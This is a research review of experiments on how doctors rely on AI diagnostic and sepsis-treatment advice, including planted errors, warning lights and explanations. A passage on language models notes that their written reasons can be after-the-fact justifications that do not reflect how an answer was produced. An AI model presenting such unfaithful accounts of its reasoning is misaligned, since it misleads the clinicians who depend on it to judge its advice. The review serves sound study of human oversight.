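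Some students saw the system's uncertainty, as probabilities for several diagnoses, instead of a single recommendation. There is no sign that this made them more careful with explanations. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered the probability they gave the correct diagnosis by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points among students who saw a single recommendation, though this difference could be due to chance.

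Explanations still helped on average, since the advice was usually right. The students put an average of about 68% on the correct diagnosis without explanations and 71% with them, calculated from the figures in the main table. The explanations brought students closer to always deferring to the AI, but a student who put everything on its answer every time would have done better, averaging 73%.

Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, and estimate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always giving them. They did not test this rule with users. The rule would work only if the model were usually less confident when it was wrong.

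### How to test an explanation separately from the advice

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to keep the diagnosis the same and change only the accompanying text. They could ask a model for one diagnosis per case, then randomly show some users the diagnosis alone and others the same diagnosis with its explanation. Spitzer and colleagues compared different prompts, which changed both the diagnoses and the explanations. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, the AI was correct about 73% of the time with and without explanations, so better advice cannot account for the effect of the explanations.

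The cases would need to include plenty of wrong diagnoses, because four or five mistakes show little about how people handle errors in general. Users would record their own judgement first, as Schemmer's ratios require. Another group could see text of the same length that only restates the case. If that text worked as well as the explanation, any gain would probably come from the extra reading time or the fluent writing rather than the reasoning.

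In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations increased how often people followed right advice by 4.7 percentage points but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed 27 people a prediction and then its explanation. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0% when the prediction was right and stayed at 33.7% when it was wrong. Showing the explanation separately isolates what it adds, but a study with so few people could easily miss a modest effect.

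*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a design that also varies the AI's stated certainty. Participants see right and wrong advice at high and low certainty, with an explanation of the answer, an explanation of the uncertainty, or neither. The design can test whether an explanation helps people notice doubtful advice or makes them overlook a low certainty score. Participants can also choose to do more research instead of using the prediction, an option a doctor would have but most experiments leave out.

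The evidence from dermatologists is mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when the AI gave only predictions and 82.7% when it also gave explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Because the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill between groups cannot explain the gain, but they saw the explanations in the later phase, so practice may have contributed. Berger and colleagues reanalysed an earlier set of dermatologists' judgements, in which adding explanations to the AI's advice brought no improvement. Their tie-breaker method raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on the same data.

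### Does the text report how the model reached its answer?

A language model writes text in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it. Reasoning steps written before the answer can therefore affect it, and asking for them often makes models more accurate, but reasons written afterwards cannot have produced the answer. In the melanoma case that Spitzer and colleagues published, GPT-4's step-by-step explanation gave the diagnosis first, so the reasons that followed were a justification for an answer it had already written.

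The explanations in the trial by Xu and colleagues had even less connection to the diagnosis. An image classifier made the prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V could describe features of the photograph that fitted the prediction, but it had no record of how the classifier had reached it. It wrote reasons for right and wrong predictions in the same way.

Even the steps a model writes before its answer may not accurately describe how it produced that answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite several studies that found mismatches between the two. They add that users often see only a summary of the steps, which another model may have written. They worry that users will defer to a system because text that looks like reasoning can make it seem like an expert that has thought the case through. They want developers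 to stop asking models for reasons to show to users, at least until someone demonstrates that these reasons help people reject wrong answers.

For some kinds of checking, it doesn't matter how the model reached its answer. GPT-4's explanation in the melanoma case had a step headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description gave no pathology result. It said only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. A radiologist could catch this by rereading the description. Even an after-the-fact justification can be useful in this way if the user takes the time to compare it with the case.

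A written explanation may not reveal that a model has relied on a shortcut. In Jabbour's experiment, one model that was supposed to detect pneumonia actually measured age. Its heat maps highlighted bones, which gave doctors a clue. A language model asked to justify the same prediction might write a plausible paragraph about the lungs. Everything in it could be true of the patient, and the doctor would have no sign that the prediction was based on age.

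Lack and colleagues argue that faithfulness alone would not be enough, because an accurate account of how a model reached a wrong answer may still convince the user. They compare AI with drugs, which doctors prescribe based on clinical trials even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. On this view, hospitals should judge a system by whether using it improves patients' outcomes, and tell doctors which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong.

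## Planted errors in chatbot advice: training, warning signals and patient outcomes

Doctors may need something other than an AI's explanations to help them reject its wrong answers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested courses on how language models fail, warnings next to doubtful advice, feedback on what happened to patients, and figures on how often the system had been right before. They mostly did this by planting errors in the advice and counting how many the doctors accepted.

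### Trained doctors and planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025, and NEJM AI published it in 2026.

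Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to the research digest NEJM Clinician.

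The errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration. In an invented example, a woman becomes breathless a week after knee surgery because of a blood clot in her lung. Advice containing this kind of error might list pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis, citing her mild fever but leaving out the operation. Everything in the text would be plausible, but a doctor who went back to the vignette could notice that the surgery was missing.

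AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) sets out how the researchers planned to score each vignette:

- The physician names three possible diagnoses and earns one point for each plausible one.
- For each diagnosis, the physician lists findings that support it and findings that oppose it. Partly correct findings earn one point and fully correct ones earn two.
- The physician picks a top diagnosis, which earns one point if it is reasonable and two if it is the best answer.
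- The physician proposes up to three next steps, again for one or two points.

In the invented case, a physician who settled on pneumonia would lose points for the top diagnosis and probably for the next steps, but could still earn some by listing a clot as the second possibility. The score therefore measures partial harm to a physician's answers that a count of correct diagnoses would miss. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which version of the advice each participant had received.

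| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six vignettes, including the three where both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group must have scored about 62% on the vignettes with planted errors (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). The same calculation for the top diagnosis also gives about 62%. The errors therefore lowered scores a lot where they occurred, but some physicians must have noticed them or never opened the advice.

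Every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show how untrained physicians would have scored or whether the training helped. Testing that would require randomly assigning doctors to take the course or not, then giving both groups the same flawed advice. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with half-wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone, or how often physicians rejected advice that was right.

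In a smaller exercise, reported in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot built into a web application. They did not reliably tell when the AI was helping their reasoning and when it was harming it.

A general course teaches doctors that a model makes mistakes but not where it tends to make them. After their chest X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues suggested letting doctors practise on a library of test cases chosen to show a particular system's strengths and weaknesses. They described the form such training should take as an open research question.

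### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the result of Qazi's trial should not be called automation bias, because wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A doctor who reads a persuasive argument for pneumonia may stop considering clots, whether the argument came from ChatGPT, a textbook or a consultant.

The trial can't answer this objection, because all the wrong advice came from the same source. A trial that could answer it would need two more groups, who would read the same recommendations, with and without the errors, but believe that a colleague had written them. The part of the harm that is specific to AI would then be:

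(score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right colleague's advice − score with wrong colleague's advice)

If wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points whether it was attributed to an AI or a colleague, the difference would be zero and the objection would be correct. If the drop were 14 points with the AI label and 6 with the colleague label, the AI label would account for 8 points.

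Two experiments with other kinds of advice have made comparisons like this, and neither found that doctors defer more to an AI. Gaube and colleagues attributed identical X-ray advice to either an AI or a radiologist, and the label made no significant difference to accuracy. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care doctors diagnostic information from either an AI or a dipstick test. The two were equally accurate, but doctors changed their estimates 41% less when the information came from the AI. They under-relied on the AI, at least compared with how they treated a familiar test.

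These results support the objection, but they don't account for how chatbots write. A language model writes fluent, detailed arguments for any diagnosis, right or wrong, while a busy colleague may write only a line or two. A study that only swaps the label on the same text would not detect any harm caused by the writing itself. To measure that harm, the study could give another group the same wrong diagnosis as a short note.

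Whether doctors would also believe the same mistake from a colleague matters more to the people designing the training than to patients, since a patient treated for the wrong disease is harmed either way. If any well-argued mistake misleads doctors, a course about AI in particular addresses the wrong problem. It might help more to have doctors write down their own diagnosis before reading anyone else's.

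Even if doctors would trust a colleague's advice equally, they could still be showing automation bias by trusting the AI more than they should. The trial doesn't establish that they trusted it too much either. The physicians with unaltered advice scored 85%, so ChatGPT's recommendations were presumably good in general, and participants had no reason to expect errors in half of them.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

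In a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues tested whether warnings help. They recruited 72 physicians with AI training and gave them six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone received planted errors in three of the six. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the other half also saw two kinds of warning.

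The first was a statement at the top of the panel of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. The second was specific to each case, and consisted of a numerical rating and a coloured light. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registration, the researchers planned to produce the light as follows:

1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate how confident they are in the recommendation.
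2. The software averages the three ratings, so that one overconfident model has less influence.
3. If the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, the light is red.
4. If it is above that but below 100%, the light is orange.
5. If it is 100%, the light is green, though the usual safety warnings stay on the screen.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%. If the three models gave certainty ratings of 95%, 85% and 60%, the average would be 80% and the light would be red. Ratings of 99%, 98% and 97% would make it orange, because the average is 100% only when all three ratings are 100%.

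Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, but the abstract gives a single score for all six vignettes rather than separate scores for right and wrong advice. It also doesn't state how often the red light appeared on a planted error.

Several different patterns could produce the same 7.6 points:

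| What the warnings might have done | Change when advice was wrong | Change when advice was right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped doctors spot errors at no cost | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 |
| Made doctors more suspicious of everything | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 |
| Made doctors read more carefully throughout | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |

The second pattern would not be worthwhile in practice. Half the advice in the trial was wrong, so distrusting it helped more often than it would with a more accurate system. If a system were wrong in only one case in ten, the same warnings would do more harm than good (0.1 × 20.2 − 0.9 × 5.0 = −2.5 points). The first pattern would be worthwhile at any error rate, although at one in ten its average gain would shrink to 1.5 points.

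A group that saw lights in random colours would help separate these explanations. If random lights worked as well as real ones, the benefit would come from being warned at all. The trial also combined the accuracy statement with the lights, so it can't show which mattered.

Planted errors are convenient because researchers know exactly where they are, but they may make the warning lights look better than they would be with a model's natural errors. The researchers had written the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating text that it might never have produced. Its own mistakes would probably be harder for it to catch, because whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis could also lead it to rate that diagnosis highly. The other two models might catch some of these mistakes, but they may also share some of GPT-5.1's weaknesses.

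The second trial used a newer model, and no group in it received error-free advice, so the size of the loss from errors in that trial is unknown. Its results therefore don't show that the warnings recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial.

### Recovery data that contradicted the AI

Doctors might also discover that a system is faulty by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians the chance to do this in two online experiments, with 105 physicians in the first and 118 in the second.

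The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, using a drug still in development. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

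The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, it had no effect on any patient, and 70% recovered with or without it.

| | Experiment 1: "high" | Experiment 1: "low" | Experiment 2: "high" | Experiment 2: "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
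| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug far more often to patients with the "high" label and rated it about 20 points more effective for them. In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "low" patients, six or seven of whom would have recovered with it. The average physician also withheld it from one or two "high" patients who would have recovered with it.

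In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients labelled "high" and 17 labelled "low". About 70% of each group would recover, or around 19 and 12 patients. A physician who compared the two treated groups could see that the label made little difference to recovery.

But a physician who looked only at how many patients recovered under each label would have got the opposite impression. Overall, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover and only 14 of the 30 "low" ones. Physicians created this gap by acting on the labels and giving the "low" patients less of the drug, which made the labels look right.

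Even the proper comparison was not conclusive for a single physician, because with 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, the recovery rates could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance. A physician who believed the AI at first could reasonably have still believed it to some extent at the end. But chance doesn't explain the average across more than 100 physicians, since it would have favoured the "low" patients about as often as the "high" ones.

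The second experiment provided stronger evidence about the drug. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and roughly 70% of each group recovered. These results were enough to rule out the drug being very effective, yet physicians rated it 67.6 for one type of patient and 47.2 for the other. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

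The physicians rated the drug close to 70 for "high" patients in both experiments, although it worked in only one. About 70% of treated patients recovered, so the illusion may have arisen because physicians rated the drug by that figure and ignored the untreated patients. That would be a basic mistake in judging a treatment, but it has little to do with AI. The 20-point gap in ratings between the labels is better evidence that the classification misled them.

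Even that gap may not depend on the classification coming from an AI. In an earlier study, the same researchers found a similar pattern among internet volunteers, using a classification they had not described as AI-based. The new experiments had no group with labels from a human source, so Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here too.

After seeing all 60 patients in the first experiment, the physicians rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted how they gave out the drug. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about their trust in a system might therefore learn little about which of them would follow it too readily.

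Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been partly sensible. The disease and drug were fictional, so the physicians had no prior knowledge to check the AI's labels against, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and many probably assumed it had. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and relied on the participants' own statements that they were doctors.

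In some ways, though, the task was easier than real practice. The doctors saw every outcome at once, including those of patients who went untreated. A cardiologist who dismisses a high-risk rating from EchoGo Pro may never learn what happened to the patient. Doctors who can't see a faulty pattern in 60 complete results are unlikely to see it in scattered ones unless somebody collects and analyses the data for them.

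### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A provider could do that analysis and tell users how often its system is right. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several ways of doing so, with 272 American adults from Prolific who needed no professional expertise. For each of 40 people in census data, participants saw details such as age, education and working hours, and predicted whether the person earned more than $80,000. One group worked without AI. The others saw predictions from a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases, either alone or with one of three figures:

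- the model's overall accuracy, 80%
- its confidence in that prediction
- its accuracy for similar people, along with its overall accuracy

To calculate the last figure, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the first would be wrong. The tree sorts people into groups using a series of simple questions about them. The figure on the screen for each person was the share of people in that person's group whom the first model had classified correctly, such as 82.5%. The tree was only 66% accurate at telling the first model's right predictions from its wrong ones.

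The last three columns of the table compare the odds of following the AI with the odds among people who saw the prediction alone. The odds are the chance of following the AI divided by the chance of not following it, and a ratio of 2.0 means the odds were twice as high. The ratios are calculated from the published statistical models, which also account for age and practice-round score.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | AI right | AI wrong, low figure shown | AI wrong, high figure shown |
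|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| With confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| With accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI but hardly changed their accuracy. That makes sense, because people can't tell which predictions to doubt from a number that is the same for every case. Participants may also have learned little from it. They all had ten practice cases first and found out after each answer whether it was right, so even those who saw only the prediction could form a good idea of how reliable the AI was. Doctors seldom get such feedback, so an overall figure might be more useful to them.

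The accuracy statement in Qazi's second trial was a figure of this kind. If doctors respond as these participants did, the coloured lights probably had more effect than the statement.

Seeing either the AI's confidence scores or its accuracy for similar people helped participants tell good predictions from bad ones. Both groups did significantly better than people without AI, but Behzad and colleagues recruited the group without AI separately, so the fairer comparison is with people who saw only the prediction. Compared with them, participants did 3.5 points better with confidence scores and 2.5 points better with accuracy for similar people, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Always accepting the AI's prediction would have given 80%, so even the best group improved little on the model alone.

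Both figures also had a drawback. People were less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice when the figure was low, but when it was high, they were more likely to follow that advice than if they had seen no figure. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's eight errors came with a low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. A system whose errors mostly came with high figures could leave its users worse off.

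Behzad and colleagues picked cases in which the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were either both above 80% or both below it. This let them compare how people respond to each figure, but the experiment can't show which figure is better at flagging errors because it left out cases in which only one would have given a warning.

Wang and other members of the team apply the results to medicine in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026). They recommend telling physicians how a system has performed on similar cases, which they describe as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support that description. In those cases, participants who saw the AI's accuracy for similar people had almost twice the odds of following the wrong prediction as participants who saw the prediction alone. They followed it less often than participants who saw a confidence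 score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

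## Sepsis treatment: checking advice when time is short and the right answer is unknown

Often nobody knows the right treatment for a patient with sepsis, so the provider of a decision-support system can't tell users how often its advice has been right. Sepsis can make blood pressure fall so low that too little blood reaches the organs. Intensive care doctors respond with fluids through a drip, drugs called vasopressors that raise blood pressure, or both. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. The patient may later need diuretics, which make the body shed fluid.

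### Why the decision is hard to check

Experts with the same information choose different treatments. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave difficult cases to 228 American critical care doctors. Without AI, the doctors between them chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 options. The outcome also comes late, after many such decisions, so it is hard to attribute it to any one of them, and nobody can see what a different dose would have done for the same patient.

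Hospital records only partly fill this gap. The same researchers compared an AI's recommendations with the treatments that 6,928 past patients had received. The AI had treated none of them, so the researchers gave more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what it would have recommended. For every four hours of treatment, they multiplied a patient's weight by:

(chance that the AI would choose the treatment given) / (chance that doctors would choose it)

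If doctors chose the AI's preferred treatment half the time, a patient who received it for a whole day, or six periods, would get a weight of about 2⁶ = 64. A few patients can therefore dominate the result, although the researchers capped the most extreme weights. Patients who received the AI's preferred treatment may also have differed from the others in ways that the records don't show.

By this method, the AI's recommendations were better than the doctors' treatments overall. The advantage disappeared among patients with many abnormal test results or very different treatment options, the patients doctors would most want help with.

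### AI advice and other doctors' prescriptions

Researchers can measure how much advice changes a prescription even when the correct dose is unknown. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to set hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients on a computer. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses doctors had given similar patients, a dose suggested by AI, or the AI's dose with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different kinds of advice, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

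The advice came from the AI Clinician, which sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements. It uses past records to estimate which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses gives patients in each group the best chance of survival.

| What doctors saw | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
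| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes, in either direction, are relative to doses set without advice. Only the changes with AI advice were statistically significant, and the explanation made no substantial difference. This does not show that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues, because the colleagues' doses were probably closer to what participants would have prescribed anyway, which left less room for change.

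The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their group. This list may show why the software put the patient in the group, but not why the dose suits the group. Some doctors said the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

Advice made the doses doctors prescribed vary less when the recommendation was below the usual dose, but more when it was above.

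### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The same team then tested advice so extreme that most doctors would consider it dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients in a mock ward. They could examine a mannequin, read a chart and monitor, and question a researcher who played the nurse. They set doses, saw advice presented as coming from an AI, and then set the doses again.

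The researchers had written all the advice. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, with extremely high or low doses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already raised.

Doctors rated how much they agreed with the advice and separately said whether they would stop a machine from giving the dose automatically. The second question was meant to identify advice they considered dangerous, since a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it would endanger the patient.

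The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that includes cases where the doctor only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Even by that count, doctors let through about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations without asking for a senior opinion.

A third of the advice in this experiment was unsafe. If only one recommendation in 50 were unsafe, and doctors stopped safe and unsafe advice as often as they did here, about one in 18 of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. Stopping the others would take time but would not necessarily deprive patients of better treatment, because "safe" here meant only that the dose was not extreme.

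Doctors can also reject a recommendation and still let it affect their prescription. The researchers measured this as:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

If a doctor first chooses 100 ml per hour, the AI advises 300 and the doctor settles on 150, the influence is 50/200, or 0.25. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses changed less after unsafe advice (40 ml per hour) than after safe advice (80 ml per hour). The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have caught the error.

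Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe advice. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping the advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and allowed it.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where doctors looked, based on the 19 whose eye tracking worked. Their gaze rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. It rested on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. The doctors did not look significantly more at the chart or monitor when the advice was unsafe either, but they had already studied both before seeing the advice.

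This is weak evidence against explanations in general. For each patient, the researchers showed the same four explanations with both safe and unsafe advice. The explanations therefore gave doctors little help in telling a dangerous dose from a reasonable one, and doctors who ignored them may have missed no useful information.

### Taking part of the advice

A doctor can accept the fluid part of a recommendation and refuse the vasopressor part. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients, three of them with advice from the AI Clinician. The researchers chose cases in which its advice differed from what doctors usually did.

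Seven clinicians never let the advice affect their decisions. Twelve negotiated, accepting some parts of a recommendation and rejecting others. Three followed the advice completely when they were unsure and ignored it when they were confident. The remaining two followed at least part of it every time.

Clinicians could negotiate the treatment, the dose or the timing. One clinician did not object to the AI's plan to give fluids and a vasopressor together, but would have started with fluids and added the vasopressor if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. Another was glad to let the AI set the exact amount of fluid once they agreed that the patient needed some.

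Counting only full agreement misses these effects. Clinicians matched the AI on both treatments in about 42% of decisions with advice and 33% without it. Agreement with the senior doctors' most common choice fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it. Clinicians departed from that choice in 36 decisions with advice, but only six of those decisions fully matched the AI. The advice may have pushed some clinicians towards a third option, though the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

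Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. For example, a doctor can raise the patient's legs, which sends more blood to the heart, and see whether the circulation improves. If it does, more fluid may help. Ultrasound can also help doctors judge whether to give more fluid. Like the further tests that cardiologists said they would order, these checks provide information that the AI doesn't have.

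### One patient and several kinds of information

In Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the researchers tried giving doctors more to work with than a recommendation. They first observed six intensive care teams. Then 25 doctors in specialist training each treated four patients, three of them with AI information. A model found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, and seven different screens presented information drawn from them:

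- what was typical or unusual about the patient
- the risk of death, or of needing vasopressors
- how that risk differed between treatment plans
- what other doctors had done for similar patients
- a recommended plan

One case was based on a real man in his 70s, whom the researchers called Richard Sullivan. He had heart failure, poor kidney function and sepsis from an inflamed gallbladder. After two days in intensive care, he was on a ventilator and two vasopressors. He needed more and more oxygen, possibly because fluid was building up in his body.

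An appendix to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* follows one doctor through this case:

1. Before using the AI, the doctor decided against more fluid because of Richard's heart and kidneys, and planned to stop the second vasopressor.
2. The doctor entered this plan on a screen that predicted the risk of death. Too few similar patients had received the treatment for it to make a prediction.
3. The doctor tried diuretics instead, and the screen showed a lower average risk than for the other fluid options. The doctor adopted them, despite finding it "bold" to give them to a patient on vasopressors.
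4. Having added diuretics, the doctor was in no hurry to stop the second vasopressor and kept both.

The final plan kept the doctor's decision not to give fluid, added the diuretics suggested by the AI, and dropped the doctor's idea about the vasopressor. Recording the plan as either an acceptance or an override would leave out most of this detail.

Of the 19 doctors who saw diuretics mentioned for Richard, 12 considered them and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. Six doctors saw a different screen, which recommended withdrawing the second vasopressor, and all six agreed. The first doctor had abandoned this step, so the choice of screen may have affected the treatment even though the same model produced both screens.

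It is unclear whether diuretics were right for Richard. Past patients who received diuretics may have had a lower risk of death because doctors gave the drugs mainly to people who were already recovering. A prediction could also rest on as few as ten similar patients, in which case one more death among them would raise the estimated risk by 10 percentage points. Richard's real doctors gave him no fluid and continued the vasopressors. Five experts rated the possible treatments for the experiment with 228 doctors, and Richard's case was one of the three they needed to discuss most.

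### Wrong advice or a different way of practising

Heather Thompson, another patient in the study, had liver disease and had stopped producing urine. One doctor rejected the AI's suggestion to withhold vasopressors because her liver disease might be causing her kidneys to fail, in which case she might need a higher blood pressure. This objection depends on facts about her that a colleague or further tests could check.

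Another doctor agreed that a patient, Deborah Walker, might eventually need a second vasopressor, but wanted to see how she responded to fluid first. The doctor preferred to add treatments one at a time and had not found a mistake in the advice. In the experiment with 228 doctors, the expert panel gave its highest rating to between one and four treatments per case, so two doctors could choose different treatments and both be right.

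Schemmer's ratios don't work well here, because they only apply when each piece of advice is either right or wrong. A doctor who chooses one good treatment over another hasn't relied on the AI too much or too little. Some of the safe recommendations that doctors stopped in the simulation may have been choices of this kind.

A hospital could learn from overrides by asking doctors for their reasons. If several doctors objected that the software had missed the same fact, that would suggest a fault in the software, while objections that varied from doctor to doctor would suggest differences in practice. The hospital would also need to check the reasons doctors gave, since a doctor's usual practice may be wrong, or the doctor may have rejected the advice out of habit and found a medical reason afterwards.

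### Improving on a poor recommendation

The experiment with 228 doctors tested whether adapting advice leads to better choices. From October to December 2025, each doctor treated at least four patients from a set of six that included Richard. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned the doctors to receive one recommendation, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each doctor also treated one patient without AI. The expert panel, which did not see the AI's advice, rated the possible treatments.

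| What doctors saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected rate if they always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors given one recommendation did significantly better than those told which options to avoid. They also did better than doctors without AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the less direct advice to protect doctors' own reasoning, but some doctors found conflicting options frustrating, and many of those told what to avoid would rather have been told what to do.

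Doctors often improved on a poor recommendation by changing one part of it, such as keeping the fluid dose but adjusting the vasopressor. They chose these neighbouring plans in 38.8% of decisions when the recommendation was poor, compared with 25.5% without AI. When the recommendation was good, they chose them in 21.3%, compared with 48.7% without AI. Plans neighbouring a poor recommendation were top-rated much more often than plans further from it.

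Making a small adjustment works only if a good treatment lies close to the bad advice, as it often did in these six cases. Doctors also chose the exact recommended plan more often with AI than without it (26.8% versus 8.0%). This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so doctors were still open to overreliance.

The benefit may not have come from the content of the advice. One doctor said it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". A simple prompt to think again might have had a similar effect, but no group received one.

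### Patient outcomes and sepsis alerts

No patient in these experiments received the treatment the doctor chose, so the results don't show whether AI advice saves lives. Expert ratings are a reasonable substitute for patient outcomes when the goal is to spot dangerous doses. They are less useful for judging a system meant to improve on current practice, because experts might rate a better but unfamiliar treatment poorly.

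The experiments also took away one of the main ways to check advice, because the simulations did not show how patients responded to treatment. Intensive care doctors often give a little fluid and watch what happens. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* quotes one clinician as saying that "response to treatment is diagnostic information".

The mock ward also largely lacked time pressure, which is a factor in how such software is regulated. Doctors had no deadline and took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. In a real emergency, they might have less time to notice an unsafe dose or find a senior colleague.

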